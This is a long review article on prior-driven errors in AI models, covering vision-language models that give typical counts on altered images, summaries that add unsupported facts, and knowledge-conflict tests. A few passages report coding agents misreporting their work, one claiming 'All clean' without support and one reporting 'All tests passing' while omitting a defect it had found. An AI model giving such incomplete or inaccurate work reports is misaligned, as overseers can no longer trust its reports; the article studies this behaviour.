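# When AI models report what is typical instead of what is observed

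## What counts as reporting the typical instead of the observed

AI models sometimes give the answer that is usually right even though the image, document or program output they are working from shows something else. For example, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, may say "yellow" when asked the colour of a blue banana in a photo. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) opens with this example. Models that summarise patient records add statements that sound clinically reasonable but have no support in the record. *AgenticSum* (2026), a framework for clinical summaries, treats this as "prior-driven" behaviour. An agent is a model that works in steps by calling tools and reading what they return. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues,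 2026) describes one that ran a code checker, filtered the output down to one summary line and announced "All clean", although a later check found a formatting error.

In each case, the wrong answer is the one a person would have guessed without looking. This similarity between outputs isn't enough to define reporting the typical, because a misreading, a lucky guess and a lie can all produce the same words.

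### How the input becomes an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all". Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "that" about one time in twelve. The model divides the logits by a setting called temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature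 of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 59%, and at temperatures close to zero, sampling behaves like greedy decoding.

Evidence can therefore shift a model's probabilities a lot without changing its answer. Suppose the question alone puts "yellow" five logits above "blue", and the photo narrows the gap to one. Greedy decoding still prints "yellow" every time, though sampling between the two words would give "blue" about 27% of the time.

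Everything the model works from arrives as one sequence of tokens. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's text, and the model continues the sequence. Documents and tool results are also text in that sequence. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design for images, in which a vision encoder turns patches of the picture into numerical features and a learned projection maps those features into the space the language model uses for words. In the models tested in that paper, the image tokens come before the user's question.

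The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. Each position carries a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two kinds of component that do this. Attention heads put weights on earlier positions, gather information from them and write it to the current position. This is how the colour in an image token, or the failure count in a log, can reach the position where the model produces its answer. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time, and researchers have likened them to a key-value memory, in which a pattern in the input triggers a vector stored in the weights. The literature calls the facts and regularities stored in a model's weights parametric knowledge. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits.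 Because every component adds to the vector, an analyst can split the logit of "yellow" into the contributions of individual heads and blocks.

### A three-part test

The prior is what the model would answer, and how strongly, without the evidence in question. The evidence is the part of the input that settles the answer, such as the photo, the source document or the tool output. A wrong answer is a prior-driven error when three things hold:

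1. The evidence settles the answer.
2. The model gives the answer it gives without the evidence.
3. Changing the evidence leaves the answer in place.

A user shows a model a photo altered to give a dog five legs, all plainly visible, and asks how many legs the dog has. The model answers "four", the same answer it gives for the ordinary photo and for a question about dogs with no photo attached.

To check the first condition, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, asked people to count parts in 554 pairs of normal and altered images, including one of a rabbit with four ears. People were right on 98.9% of the normal images and 97.5% of the altered ones, so ambiguity in the pictures cannot explain much of the models' errors. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, also require the model to answer the same question correctly about the unaltered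 image. GPT-5 did so 78.3% of the time. It got the rest wrong even though the typical answer matched the picture, so those failures need some other explanation.

The second condition requires measuring the prior, and the result depends on the method. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked language models questions with no documents attached, recorded each answer and the background the model gave for it, and then supplied a passage that contradicted the answer. When they also gave each model its own background text as evidence and asked again, between 0.7% and 16.6% of answers changed, depending on the model and the dataset. The researchers excluded those cases because they considered a prior too weak to count if it changed when the model reread its own words.

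*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from visual questions without telling the models, and leading models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers instead told a model that it had no image and should guess, its accuracy fell. So there are at least two ways to get an answer without the image, and they give different results. Silent removal is probably the better comparison, because the model then answers as though it had an image, as it does when one is present. Ben-Levi and colleagues compare answers this way, and count a response as suspect when the answers with and without the image agree and share most of their wording. They rightly treat this label as a proxy, because agreement alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. If the typical answer is "four" and an ordinary photo also shows four, a model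 can answer "four" both times and be correct about the photo.

Researchers meet the third condition with a counterfactual input, one they have altered so that the evidence contradicts what is typical. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that five VLMs, asked whether a picture showed "an animal with 4 legs", were right on 100% of the normal pictures and about 25% of the pictures where the animal had a fifth leg. Part of that drop may come from a tendency to answer "yes". A model that always did so would score 100% and 0% on the same test, and Alzahrani and colleagues left yes/no questions out of their own study because VLMs have this tendency. Asking for a number avoids the problem.

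### When the evidence is silent

Suppose a clinical note records type 2 diabetes and mentions no drugs, but the summary adds that the patient takes metformin, a common treatment. The note neither supports nor contradicts this, so a correct summary would leave the drug out. In such cases, the first condition becomes that the source does not support the statement. The second is still roughly that the model would add metformin from the diagnosis alone.

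The third condition works differently here. An experimenter can write a different drug into the note and run the summary again. If the summary still says metformin, the model's prior is overriding explicit evidence, as with the five-legged dog. If it names the new drug, the model had been filling a gap in the original note. Both errors come from the prior, but the second kind passes a weaker test, and a model could be prone to it while reading every stated fact correctly.

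The "All clean" report belongs with the silent cases. The line that survived the filter, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", showed that a check had run but not what the result was. Yang and colleagues put 21 of the 339 claims they coded into a single category that covers both reports that conflict with a check's result and reports that the retained output does not establish. Their coding compares the report with the record but does not measure what the agent would have written with no output at all, so "All clean" is a good candidate for a prior-driven error but has not yet met the full test.

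Researchers call a summary faithful when the source supports it, whether or not it is true of the world, so a correct guess about metformin is still a fault. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) instead reserves "genuine hallucination" for claims that no credible source can verify. On a dataset of science news, human-written summaries scored below the average of five models when only the source counted, but recovered when outside knowledge counted too, because people add context on purpose. The source-only standard is the right one for judging whether a model reports what is in front of it, because a reader of the summary cannot tell which drugs came from the note.

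### Three errors that look the same

The closest alternative explanation is that the model failed to see the detail, and the three-part test does not rule this out. A model that received a blank image would answer "four" for every dog and so meet all three conditions. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues distinguish "perceptual blindness", in which the model never encodes the detail, from a failure of arbitration, the step at which a model chooses between the answer from the prior and the answer from the evidence. Using evidence from inside the models, they classify the blue banana case as a failure of arbitration. Without access to a model's internals, one can at least ask about the same detail on an object that has no usual answer. A model that counts five legs on an invented creature can evidently count to five, even if it answers "four" for a five-legged dog.

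Random error is easier to rule out because it spreads across the wrong answers. In *CounterCount*, the average VLM gave the normal count on 39.1% of altered images and some other wrong count on 11.4%, so 77% of its errors were the normal count. With four options, random choice among the three wrong ones would give the normal count about a third of the time. When the models had to supply the number themselves, 39.3% of answers were the normal count and about 14% were wrong in some other way. Sun and colleagues also separate these errors, labeling each answer correct, prior-consistent or other. Their prior-following error rate is the share of all scored answers labeled prior-consistent. Their main prompts mention the usual fact before asking the question, which makes this a stress test, and ordinary use may produce fewer such errors.

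Deliberate misreporting and an honest mistake about a test run can produce the same sentence. In one coding trace from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, the agent identified a defect and left the file unchanged. It ran the visible tests, which passed, and then filed a report that said "All tests passing". That line was accurate about the visible tests, but the report did not mention the defect. This differs from a prior-driven error because the agent's own record already contained the contrary finding, which the agent failed to pass on. When there is no such record, one can give the same log to a fresh session and ask a neutral question about it. A correct answer suggests that the error came from something in the reporting situation rather than from the prior.

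### When leaning on a prior makes sense

Relying on priors is not in itself a defect. Suppose 1 animal photo in 10,000 shows five legs, and a model perceives five legs on 95% of five-legged animals and on 1% of four-legged ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those two rates. The odds of five legs start at 1 to 9,999, and perceiving five legs multiplies them by 95, to about 1 to 105. The table shows the same calculation as counts, next to a collection in which someone has altered half the photos.

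| Per million photos | 1 in 10,000 shows five legs | Half show five legs |
|---|---|---|
| Five-legged animals | 100 | 500,000 |
| Five-legged animals read as "five" | 95 | 475,000 |
| Four-legged animals read as "five" | 9,999 | 5,000 |
| Chance of five legs after a reading of "five" | about 0.9% | about 99% |

In the ordinary world, a model that always answers "four" regardless of its reading is wrong once in 10,000 photos, while a model that always reports its reading is wrong about 100 times. When half the photos are altered, the first model is wrong 5,000 times in 10,000 and the second about 300 times. The two policies are equally accurate when slightly more than 1% of photos show five legs.

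Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove a general version of this for models that answer from retrieved documents. For any fixed rule for choosing between document and memory, the expected score is a straight line when plotted against the share of reliable documents. The best attainable score is a convex curve that never falls below any of those lines. A fixed rule therefore loses points wherever another rule would do better, so a system needs to estimate how often its evidence is right in the setting where it works. On benchmarks of altered images, the usual estimate is badly off.

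This defence of the prior applies only when perception is unreliable. If the model misread only 1 four-legged animal in 100,000 as five-legged, a reading of "five" would mean five legs about 90% of the time, even in the ordinary world. In some text tasks, the input fully determines the answer. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, decoded a simple cipher with 51% accuracy when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. In such a task, the prior can legitimately help only where the model's own decoding is unreliable. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) had reported such effects earlier and found that the probability of the output appeared to matter most. The proposed explanation is that training to predict the next token rewards probable text, and models carry this preference over to tasks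 where probability is irrelevant.

A model should weigh in the base rate when the user asks it to guess what is true, but not when the user asks it to report what it sees. Someone who screens photos for deformed animals already expects four legs. If the model mixes that expectation into its answer, the user counts it twice, and if the model answers "four" whatever the photo shows, the answer carries no information. If the model reports only what it sees, even with some errors, the user can weigh that against the base rate. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested both tasks by asking what colour the object in a recoloured picture is "here" and what colour it is "usually". For a blue strawberry, the right answers are blue and red. The models they tested often made the opposite mistake, answering the "usually" question with the colour in the picture.

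Alzahrani and colleagues told the models that some images were digitally altered and added, "Count only what you actually see." This gave the models reason to expect unusual counts and made clear that the task was to report what the image shows. If the models had been giving typical counts because unusual ones are rare, which would be reasonable, they should have changed most of their answers. Average accuracy on altered images rose by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, so reasonable use of base rates does not seem to explain much of the gap.

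### What "one failure" could mean

The banana, the summary and the test run could be the same failure in any of three senses. They could fit the same description, with each meeting the three-part test or its version for cases where the evidence doesn't address the question. They could come from the same internal computation, with the same kind of component working in the same way to make the output follow the prior. Or they could have the same remedy, so that a change to training, prompting or decoding that fixes one also fixes the others.

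A shared description is the easiest of these to establish, and it implies neither of the others. Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that two mechanisms can lead a model to answer a visual question as if it had seen an image that is not there. In one, the model answers from regularities in the text of the question. In the other, it builds false visual content internally and answers from that. Cleaning up the text of the questions could help with the first mechanism but not the second. They offer this split as a hypothesis and have not tested it causally, but it shows how the same behaviour can have different causes that need separate fixes.

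Errors that look identical can also respond differently to the same remedy. When Sun and colleagues gave VLMs crops and enlarged views of the altered detail, the closed models in their study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, improved, while several open models gained little or got worse on average. Even a remedy that works in every case would not prove that the errors share a cause. For example, printing a tool's exit code beside the agent's report would expose a wrong "All clean" whether the agent misread the log, never received the relevant lines or left them out on purpose.

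## Vision-language models that name the expected object or count

Researchers first measured this kind of error in captions. A captioning model might describe a photo of a laid table and mention a fork that isn't there. Researchers call it object hallucination when a model names an object that is not in the image. Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) introduced a measure of it, CHAIR, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. Researchers still use CHAIR on the much longer descriptions that VLMs write.

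### Scoring objects that are not there

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) compares the objects a caption mentions with the objects in the photo. Rohrbach and colleagues used MSCOCO, a collection of photos with object labels and human-written captions. They mapped caption words to the labelled categories, so that "player" counted as a person, and checked them against both the labels and the human captions. When they used only one of the two, the measured hallucination rates were too high.

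CHAIR consists of two scores:

- CHAIR-i is the number of mentions of absent objects divided by the number of all object mentions.
- CHAIR-s is the number of sentences or captions with at least one absent object divided by the number of all sentences or captions.

Suppose ten captions mention 40 objects, four of which are absent from the images, and those four errors fall in three captions. CHAIR-i is then 10% and CHAIR-s is 30%. CHAIR-s also depends on caption length. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. If each mention has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 19% of captions with four objects contain an error, compared with 64% of descriptions with twenty.

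Neither score shows why the model named the object. A model that mistakes a spoon for a fork gets the same score as one that writes "fork" because tables usually have forks. To investigate the causes of these errors, Rohrbach and colleagues also considered how consistent they were with the image and with a language model. If a language model would have written the same word from the preceding text alone, the prior is a more likely explanation.

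Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, argued that existing evaluation was sensitive to the wording of the instruction and favoured short captions. They proposed a test called POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version with 500 images from each of three datasets. Each image has three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The whole set is repeated for each of three ways to choose the absent objects, for a total of 27,000 questions.

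*One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) describes three settings for choosing objects that are absent from an image. The random setting picks any absent object. The popular setting picks from the more frequent half of the categories in the dataset. The adversarial setting picks the absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the image.

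POPE reports accuracy, precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right), recall (the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes") and F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A single one of these numbers can mislead. In the random setting, an early model called MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to all but one of 3,000 questions (99.97%). Its recall was 100%, its precision 50.02% and its F1 66.68%. A model can therefore reach an F1 of about 67% without using the images. Because MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to almost every question, its errors also don't show that it expected those particular objects.

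Models tend to name absent objects that usually accompany the ones in the picture, as their training would lead us to expect. If forks appear in 5% of training captions but in 60% of those that mention a plate and a table, a model that learns to predict the next word learns both frequencies. Once it has recognised a plate and a table, "fork" becomes a probable word even if nothing in the image looks like one. The popular setting tests the effect of an object's overall frequency, and the adversarial setting tests the effect of its frequency given the rest of the scene.

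This makes the prior harder to measure. Removing the whole photo also removes the plate and table that make the model likely to report a fork. A better comparison covers only the spot where the fork would be. Lower scores in the adversarial setting could also have other causes. Objects that occur together sometimes look alike, as forks and spoons do, and an object that fits the scene is more likely to be in the photo but unlabeled.

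### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

A missing fork is unremarkable, and a model may not have checked for it. *Vision Language Models are Biased*, by Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, instead covers pictures in which a well-known subject has one visible feature wrong. The researchers made 1,392 images in seven domains, at three resolutions each. They used image generators for the animals and logos, and people rejected any poor or debatable results. The researchers made the remaining images with code.

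The questions do not hint at the usual answer. For animals, the two wordings are "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal." The table gives the averages for five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

| Domain | What the researchers changed | Correct | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Added a leg to 23 birds and 68 mammals | 2% | 94% |
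| Logos | Altered points, circles, stripes or curves on car and shoe logos | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | Added or removed one star or stripe | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | Removed or replaced one piece in the starting position of chess or xiangqi (Chinese chess) | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | Added or removed one row or column | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | Redrew some illusions so that the textbook answer is wrong | 51% | 49% |
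| Patterned grids | Made one cell break the pattern of its neighbours | 22% | 43% |

Mean accuracy across the domains was 17.05%. The typical answer made up 75.70% of all answers, and therefore about 91% of the errors. The illusions raise the mean accuracy because about half of those drawings are unmodified, so the familiar answer is right for them. Without the illusions, mean accuracy is about 11%, and the typical answer is still about 90% of the errors.

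Before this test, Vo and colleagues checked that the models knew the subjects. They showed the models 66 unaltered images from every domain except the grids, and asked them to identify each subject and give its usual count. For each illusion, they asked for its name, the question that goes with it and the correct answer. All five models scored 100%. This shows that the models recognised a puma and knew that it has four legs, but not that they could count the legs, because a model could pass by recognising the animal and recalling "four".

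The grids show that an expectation can also come from the picture itself. The researchers invented these patterns, so the models could not have memorised them. Even so, 56% of the wrong answers matched the count that the surrounding cells suggested. The other wrong answers, about a third of all answers, fitted neither the cell nor the pattern. Plain miscounting was therefore common when the models had no stored fact to rely on.

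In a study with 78 participants, those who saw an altered picture of an animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time. With only 0.2 seconds, accuracy fell to 50%, and 34% of answers were the typical count. So people also rely on the usual count when they have too little time to look, though much less than the models did.

### What strengthens or weakens the pull

Several experiments vary how strongly the input suggests the familiar subject. When the researchers printed the subject's name at the top of the image, such as "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes, mean accuracy fell by 4.49 points to 12.56%. The rest of the image was unchanged, so the drop cannot come from a harder counting task. Accuracy fell by more than 6 points each for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, and by less than 3 each for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

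Removing the background instead raised accuracy by 21.09 points to 38.14% and cut the share of typical answers by 40.58 points to 35.12%. About half of the lost typical answers became correct ones. The rest became other wrong answers, which rose from 7% to 27% of the total. Even without the familiar context, many of the models couldn't count the parts. The method of removal differed between domains. For photos, it cut the subject out of the scene, which may have made the detail easier to find as well as making the subject harder to recognise.

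Instructions helped much less. Telling the models to rely only on what is visible added 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check their answer added 2.70. On the animals, an instruction to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy only from 2.1% to 2.8%.

A stronger hint helped GPT-4.1 much more than o4-mini. The researchers gave both models one labelled picture of a normal animal and one of a five-legged animal, then warned that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the typical count fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy reached only 8%. GPT-4.1's improvement is hard to interpret because three quarters of the altered animals were five-legged mammals, so a model that always answered "five" would have scored 75%. Testing the models on normal animals with the same hint, which would then be false,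 would show how much of the gain came from guessing.

Models that point at what they count did far better on the animals. Moondream-2B, a small model whose counting function lists each item's coordinates, was right 74% of the time, and Molmo-72B scored 90% when it pointed. So at least some VLMs can find the extra leg. But the advantage didn't extend to every domain. Molmo-72B scored only 9% on logos with pointing.

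General image tools helped less, partly because o4-mini rarely used them. In ChatGPT, where it could crop and enlarge pictures, it did so for 30% of questions and answered 52% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy was 25%, compared with 23% without tools. It chose when to use the tools, so the 52% may partly reflect easier questions.

The larger open models gave the typical answer more often than the smaller ones. Qwen2.5-VL gave it 53% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 68% of the time with 72 billion, and the two Pixtral models differed in the same way. Vo and colleagues suggest that larger models may have learned the usual facts more firmly, but two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule.

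The newest models in their results are Grok-4, at 17.71%, and GPT-5, at 30.72%. More than half of GPT-5's advantage over o4-mini comes from the chess pieces, where it scored 85%, compared with 5% on the animals. The closest comparison for models released in 2026 comes from Alzahrani and colleagues, who tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. On average, those models were right on about half of the altered images. The pictures and answer format differ between the two studies, so the results can't be compared directly to measure progress since GPT-5, but they show that the problem persisted into 2026.

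### Testing knowledge and perception first

VLind-Bench, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues (2025), tests models for a language prior, the part of the prior that comes from text. Before this test, it checks that the model knows what is normal and recognises what the picture shows.

Suppose a picture shows a mouse larger than a cat. Two preliminary questions check whether the model knows that mice are normally smaller than cats and whether it recognises both animals. If it fails either question, its answer about their sizes in the picture does not count as evidence of a prior. For example, if a model gets 30 of 100 such pictures wrong but failed to recognise the animals in 20 of those 30, excluding those 20 leaves 10 errors in 80 pictures, and the error rate attributed to the prior falls from 30% to 12.5%.

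The method depends on the perception question testing the altered detail itself. A model can recognise a dog without detecting its fifth leg, so a question about the dog would not rule out a failure to see the leg. The knowledge check by Vo and colleagues has the same limitation, since it did not require the models to show that they perceived the altered detail.

The highest VLind-Bench score that Vo and colleagues list is 89.4%, by GPT-4o, which is older than any of the five models in their main test. They note that the benchmark's questions contain a biased statement, which should make them harder. But the questions are yes-or-no, so a model that guesses is right about half the time, much more often than if it had to guess a number of legs or stripes. The gap between 89% and 17% is therefore weak evidence of whether models have improved or declined.

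### Why a blue strawberry is easier than a fifth leg

*Pixels versus Priors* (Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Visual-Counterfact, a dataset that includes familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. When asked for the colour in the picture, VLMs named the altered colour well over 80% of the time. Lietzow and colleagues similarly found that models often gave the pictured colour, even when asked about the usual one. Other researchers have since used the Visual-Counterfact pictures to study how the pictured and usual colours compete as answers inside a model.

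Some VLMs usually answer from the image when an object has the wrong colour, while others almost never do when an animal has an extra leg. One difference is how much of the image shows the unusual feature. Suppose the vision encoder divides an image into 576 patches and a blue strawberry covers half of them. Nearly 300 patches contain blue, and any few of them are enough to answer the question. A dog's fifth leg might cover only ten patches, and the other four legs look normal.

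The results by Vo and colleagues partly fit this explanation. The models scored 18% on shoe logos, which fill much of the picture, and 0.4% on the much smaller car logos. Raising the resolution from 384 to 1,152 pixels increased accuracy only from 15% to 18%. But the logo fills the same share of the image at either resolution, so this doesn't rule out an effect of relative size.

Accuracy also depends on the task. Counting legs requires a model to tell each leg from its neighbours and keep a total, while naming a colour requires only one property that is the same across the object. Sun and colleagues compared several tasks on the same models, using prompts that stated the usual fact first. On altered pictures, GPT-5 was right 57.7% of the time when asked whether something was present and 15.1% when asked to count. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.3% and 19.5%. Both models did well on both tasks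 with unaltered pictures, where GPT-5 scored 97.1% for presence and 93.2% for counting. Counting therefore seems especially vulnerable, although presence questions are also easier to guess.

GPT-5 was much better at the chessboard than at the dog's legs, though, even though a chessboard has far more pieces than a dog has legs, so difficulty in counting cannot be the whole explanation. Regular squares make it easier to count step by step. The strength of the prior probably also matters. A board with 31 pieces is ordinary after the first capture, whereas almost every dog in the training data has four legs. Colours also vary more than leg counts do, since strawberries are pale before they ripen and bananas turn brown.

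Visual-Counterfact and the benchmark by Vo and colleagues differ in all of these respects, and also in the models tested, so comparing their scores cannot isolate the effect of each difference. A cleaner experiment would be to recolour one stripe of a flag and ask models for its colour. The change would be as small as an added stripe, but the models would have to name a colour instead of counting. Counting would be the main problem if accuracy stayed above 80%, whereas the size of the change would matter more if accuracy fell towards 17%.

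### Perception at the end of 2026

How much of this problem still comes from models misperceiving images? In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, 316 of them with an image. They started from questions that at least one of five recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had got wrong at least once in four tries, then arranged the questions in groups of four close variants.

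The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They passed every group when one success among repeated tries was enough, and 85.8% of groups on average when they had to be right every time on all four variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects.

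Most of these visual errors probably have little to do with stored knowledge of what is typical. In one published question, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Neither question has a typical answer that a model could give without the picture, and the same is true of most questions about paths and positions. The picture itself can still create an expectation, as the patterned grids did, for example if the letters before the third one are all green.

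*HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in models. It uses 2,876 short-answer questions that people find easy, from reading text to tracking objects, and leaves out ambiguous ones so that errors would reflect perception rather than misunderstanding.

The errors also differ in how stable they are. When Vo and colleagues ran their test five times on o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the models gave their most frequent answer to a question 93% of the time. They averaged 18% accuracy and answered only 27% of questions correctly at least once in five tries. The best models in the study by Kelly and colleagues sometimes fail on questions that they answer correctly at other times. A strong prior would produce stable errors, while intermittent ones could come from sampling with a weak prior or from unreliable perception.

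The prior is a more plausible explanation for errors on some of the text questions. In 52 of them, the model has to follow an instruction that conflicts with what it would normally output, and in another 32 it has to manipulate symbols by a rule and ignore their meaning.

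## Summaries that add plausible facts

A model asked how many legs a dog has only needs to report one fact, but a model summarising a document also chooses what to include, so it can add a plausible detail that nobody asked for. The document often doesn't mention such details, which makes them harder to trace to the model's prior than a wrong leg count.

### Contradiction, addition and inference

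*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) sorts unsupported content by where it comes from. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent information in the source, and extrinsic ones add information that a reader could not infer from it. One example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had chosen to run for mayor of London. A model wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the article mentions Khan and the office but describes Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival. Another model dated the election to 2016, which is true but extrinsic because the article doesn't give the year.

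An extrinsic hallucination can still contradict the source. A third model called the candidate "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The name "Nigel" appears nowhere in the article, which gives a different first name. The error probably came from the model's prior, since Nigel Farage led UKIP at the time and "Nigel" was a likely word after "UKIP leader".

A summary can also state something that the source only implies. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a summary that correctly mentions three fugitives, although the article never uses the word "three". Software that only matches words would flag this as an addition. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a better standard, which counts a claim as faithful if a generic reader would agree that it is true according to the document. The mention of three fugitives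 meets this standard, but the year 2016 does not, even though it is also true.

Some later papers use the two labels differently. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) uses "intrinsic" for any claim that the supplied text does not support and "extrinsic" only for claims that conflict with the real world. The year 2016 would be intrinsic by this definition.

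### Unsupported facts in BBC summaries

Maynez and colleagues used XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by a journalist. They picked 500 articles at random and collected five summaries of each, four from models trained on XSum and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in all 2,500 summaries. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three had marked at least one word in it.

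Between 73% and 79% of the models' summaries included information that wasn't in the article, as did 77% of the journalists' own. The journalists' rate is high because an XSum "summary" is the article's opening sentence, which the dataset separates from the rest. Journalists often put a full name, title or place in that sentence and don't repeat it later. The clearer difference was that the models misrepresented the article in 17% to 20% of summaries, while the journalists did so in 7%.

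The annotators then looked up whether the models' unsupported summaries were true. The best model, which was pretrained on a large body of general text, produced faithful summaries 26.9% of the time. Another 7.8% of its summaries were unfaithful but true, which is about one in nine of its unfaithful summaries.

These rates measure unfaithfulness but provide little evidence about the models' priors. The annotators compared each summary with its article, but nobody recorded what the models would have written without the article. A false addition could come from a fact the model had learned, a misreading, or a habit of filling in names whether or not the model knows any.

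### True additions and stored knowledge

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found a much larger share of true additions. They checked all 2,838 names, dates, places and numbers in 800 summaries that the model BART wrote of XSum articles. The articles supported 68% of them. Another 16% were unsupported but true, 15% were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify, and 2% misrepresented something in the article.

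About half of the added entities were true, compared with about one in nine unfaithful summaries in the earlier study. Much of the gap is probably because the studies counted different things. If a sentence adds a correct job title and a wrong age, Maynez and colleagues count one false summary, while Cao and colleagues count one true entity and one false one. The models also differed, and the earlier study counted a summary as true only if all three annotators agreed that it was.

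True additions are good evidence of stored knowledge because they are hard to produce by accident. One article mentions only "Mr Juncker", but BART's summary has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". A misreading of the article or a random choice of first name would almost never produce both the right name and the right title. True additions are weaker evidence when they are easy to guess. A model that adds "England" to every BBC story will often be right without any stored knowledge of the event.

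Much of this knowledge came from the summarisation training. Cao and colleagues compared two models that estimate how probable an entity is given the article, one trained on XSum and the other on CNN/DailyMail, another news dataset. Many true additions were probable under the XSum model but very improbable under the CNN/DailyMail model. For the entities with the largest differences in probability, the researchers retrieved the ten most similar training articles from each dataset. These entities appeared 2.19 times on average in the XSum examples and 0.77 times in the CNN/DailyMail examples.

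They also estimated the prior directly. For each entity *e*, with the rest of the summary *c* and the source article *S*, they computed two probabilities:

- the prior probability, P(*e* | *c*), from a model that saw only the rest of the summary
- the posterior probability, P(*e* | *c*, *S*), from a model that also saw the article.

False additions clustered where both probabilities were low. This is surprising if they are prior-driven errors, because their prior probability should then be high. One explanation is that a model can strongly expect some name without expecting any particular one. One summary in the dataset gives a café the false name "Waverley". If 200 café names were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.5%, yet the model would still write one of them. Such an error passes the test for a prior-driven error only if the model would pick the same name without the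 article. The probability estimates are also rough, because they come from models other than the summariser and because the rest of the summary already contains information from the article.

### Replacing the answer in the passage

A more direct test changes the source and checks whether the output changes to match. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) applies this test to models that answer a question from a passage. In its example, the question is whom the US fought in World War I, and the passage says that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The model answers "Germany". The researchers then replace "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the passage and ask again. If the model answers "Taiwan", it has followed the passage. If it still answers "Germany", it is probably relying on memory, although the passage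 may contain other clues, such as a mention of German submarines.

They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and computed a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model answered 1,000 questions correctly. After the swap, it gives the original answer 200 times, the substitute 500 times and something else 300 times. The ratio is 200 ÷ 700, or about 29%. The calculation leaves out the 300 other answers, even though some are the original answer in different words. In one case the model wrote "the astros" when the original answer was "the Houston Astros".

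A model trained on the Natural Questions dataset had a ratio of 29.5% on its training questions. On new questions, the ratio was 27.1% when the original answer had appeared somewhere in the training set and 1.5% when it had not. This is strong evidence that the errors came from memory. But a low ratio doesn't show that the model followed the passage whenever it had a competing answer in memory because, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, the model may never have learned the original answer. Longpre and colleagues required a correct answer with the passage present, but a model can meet that requirement using the passage alone.

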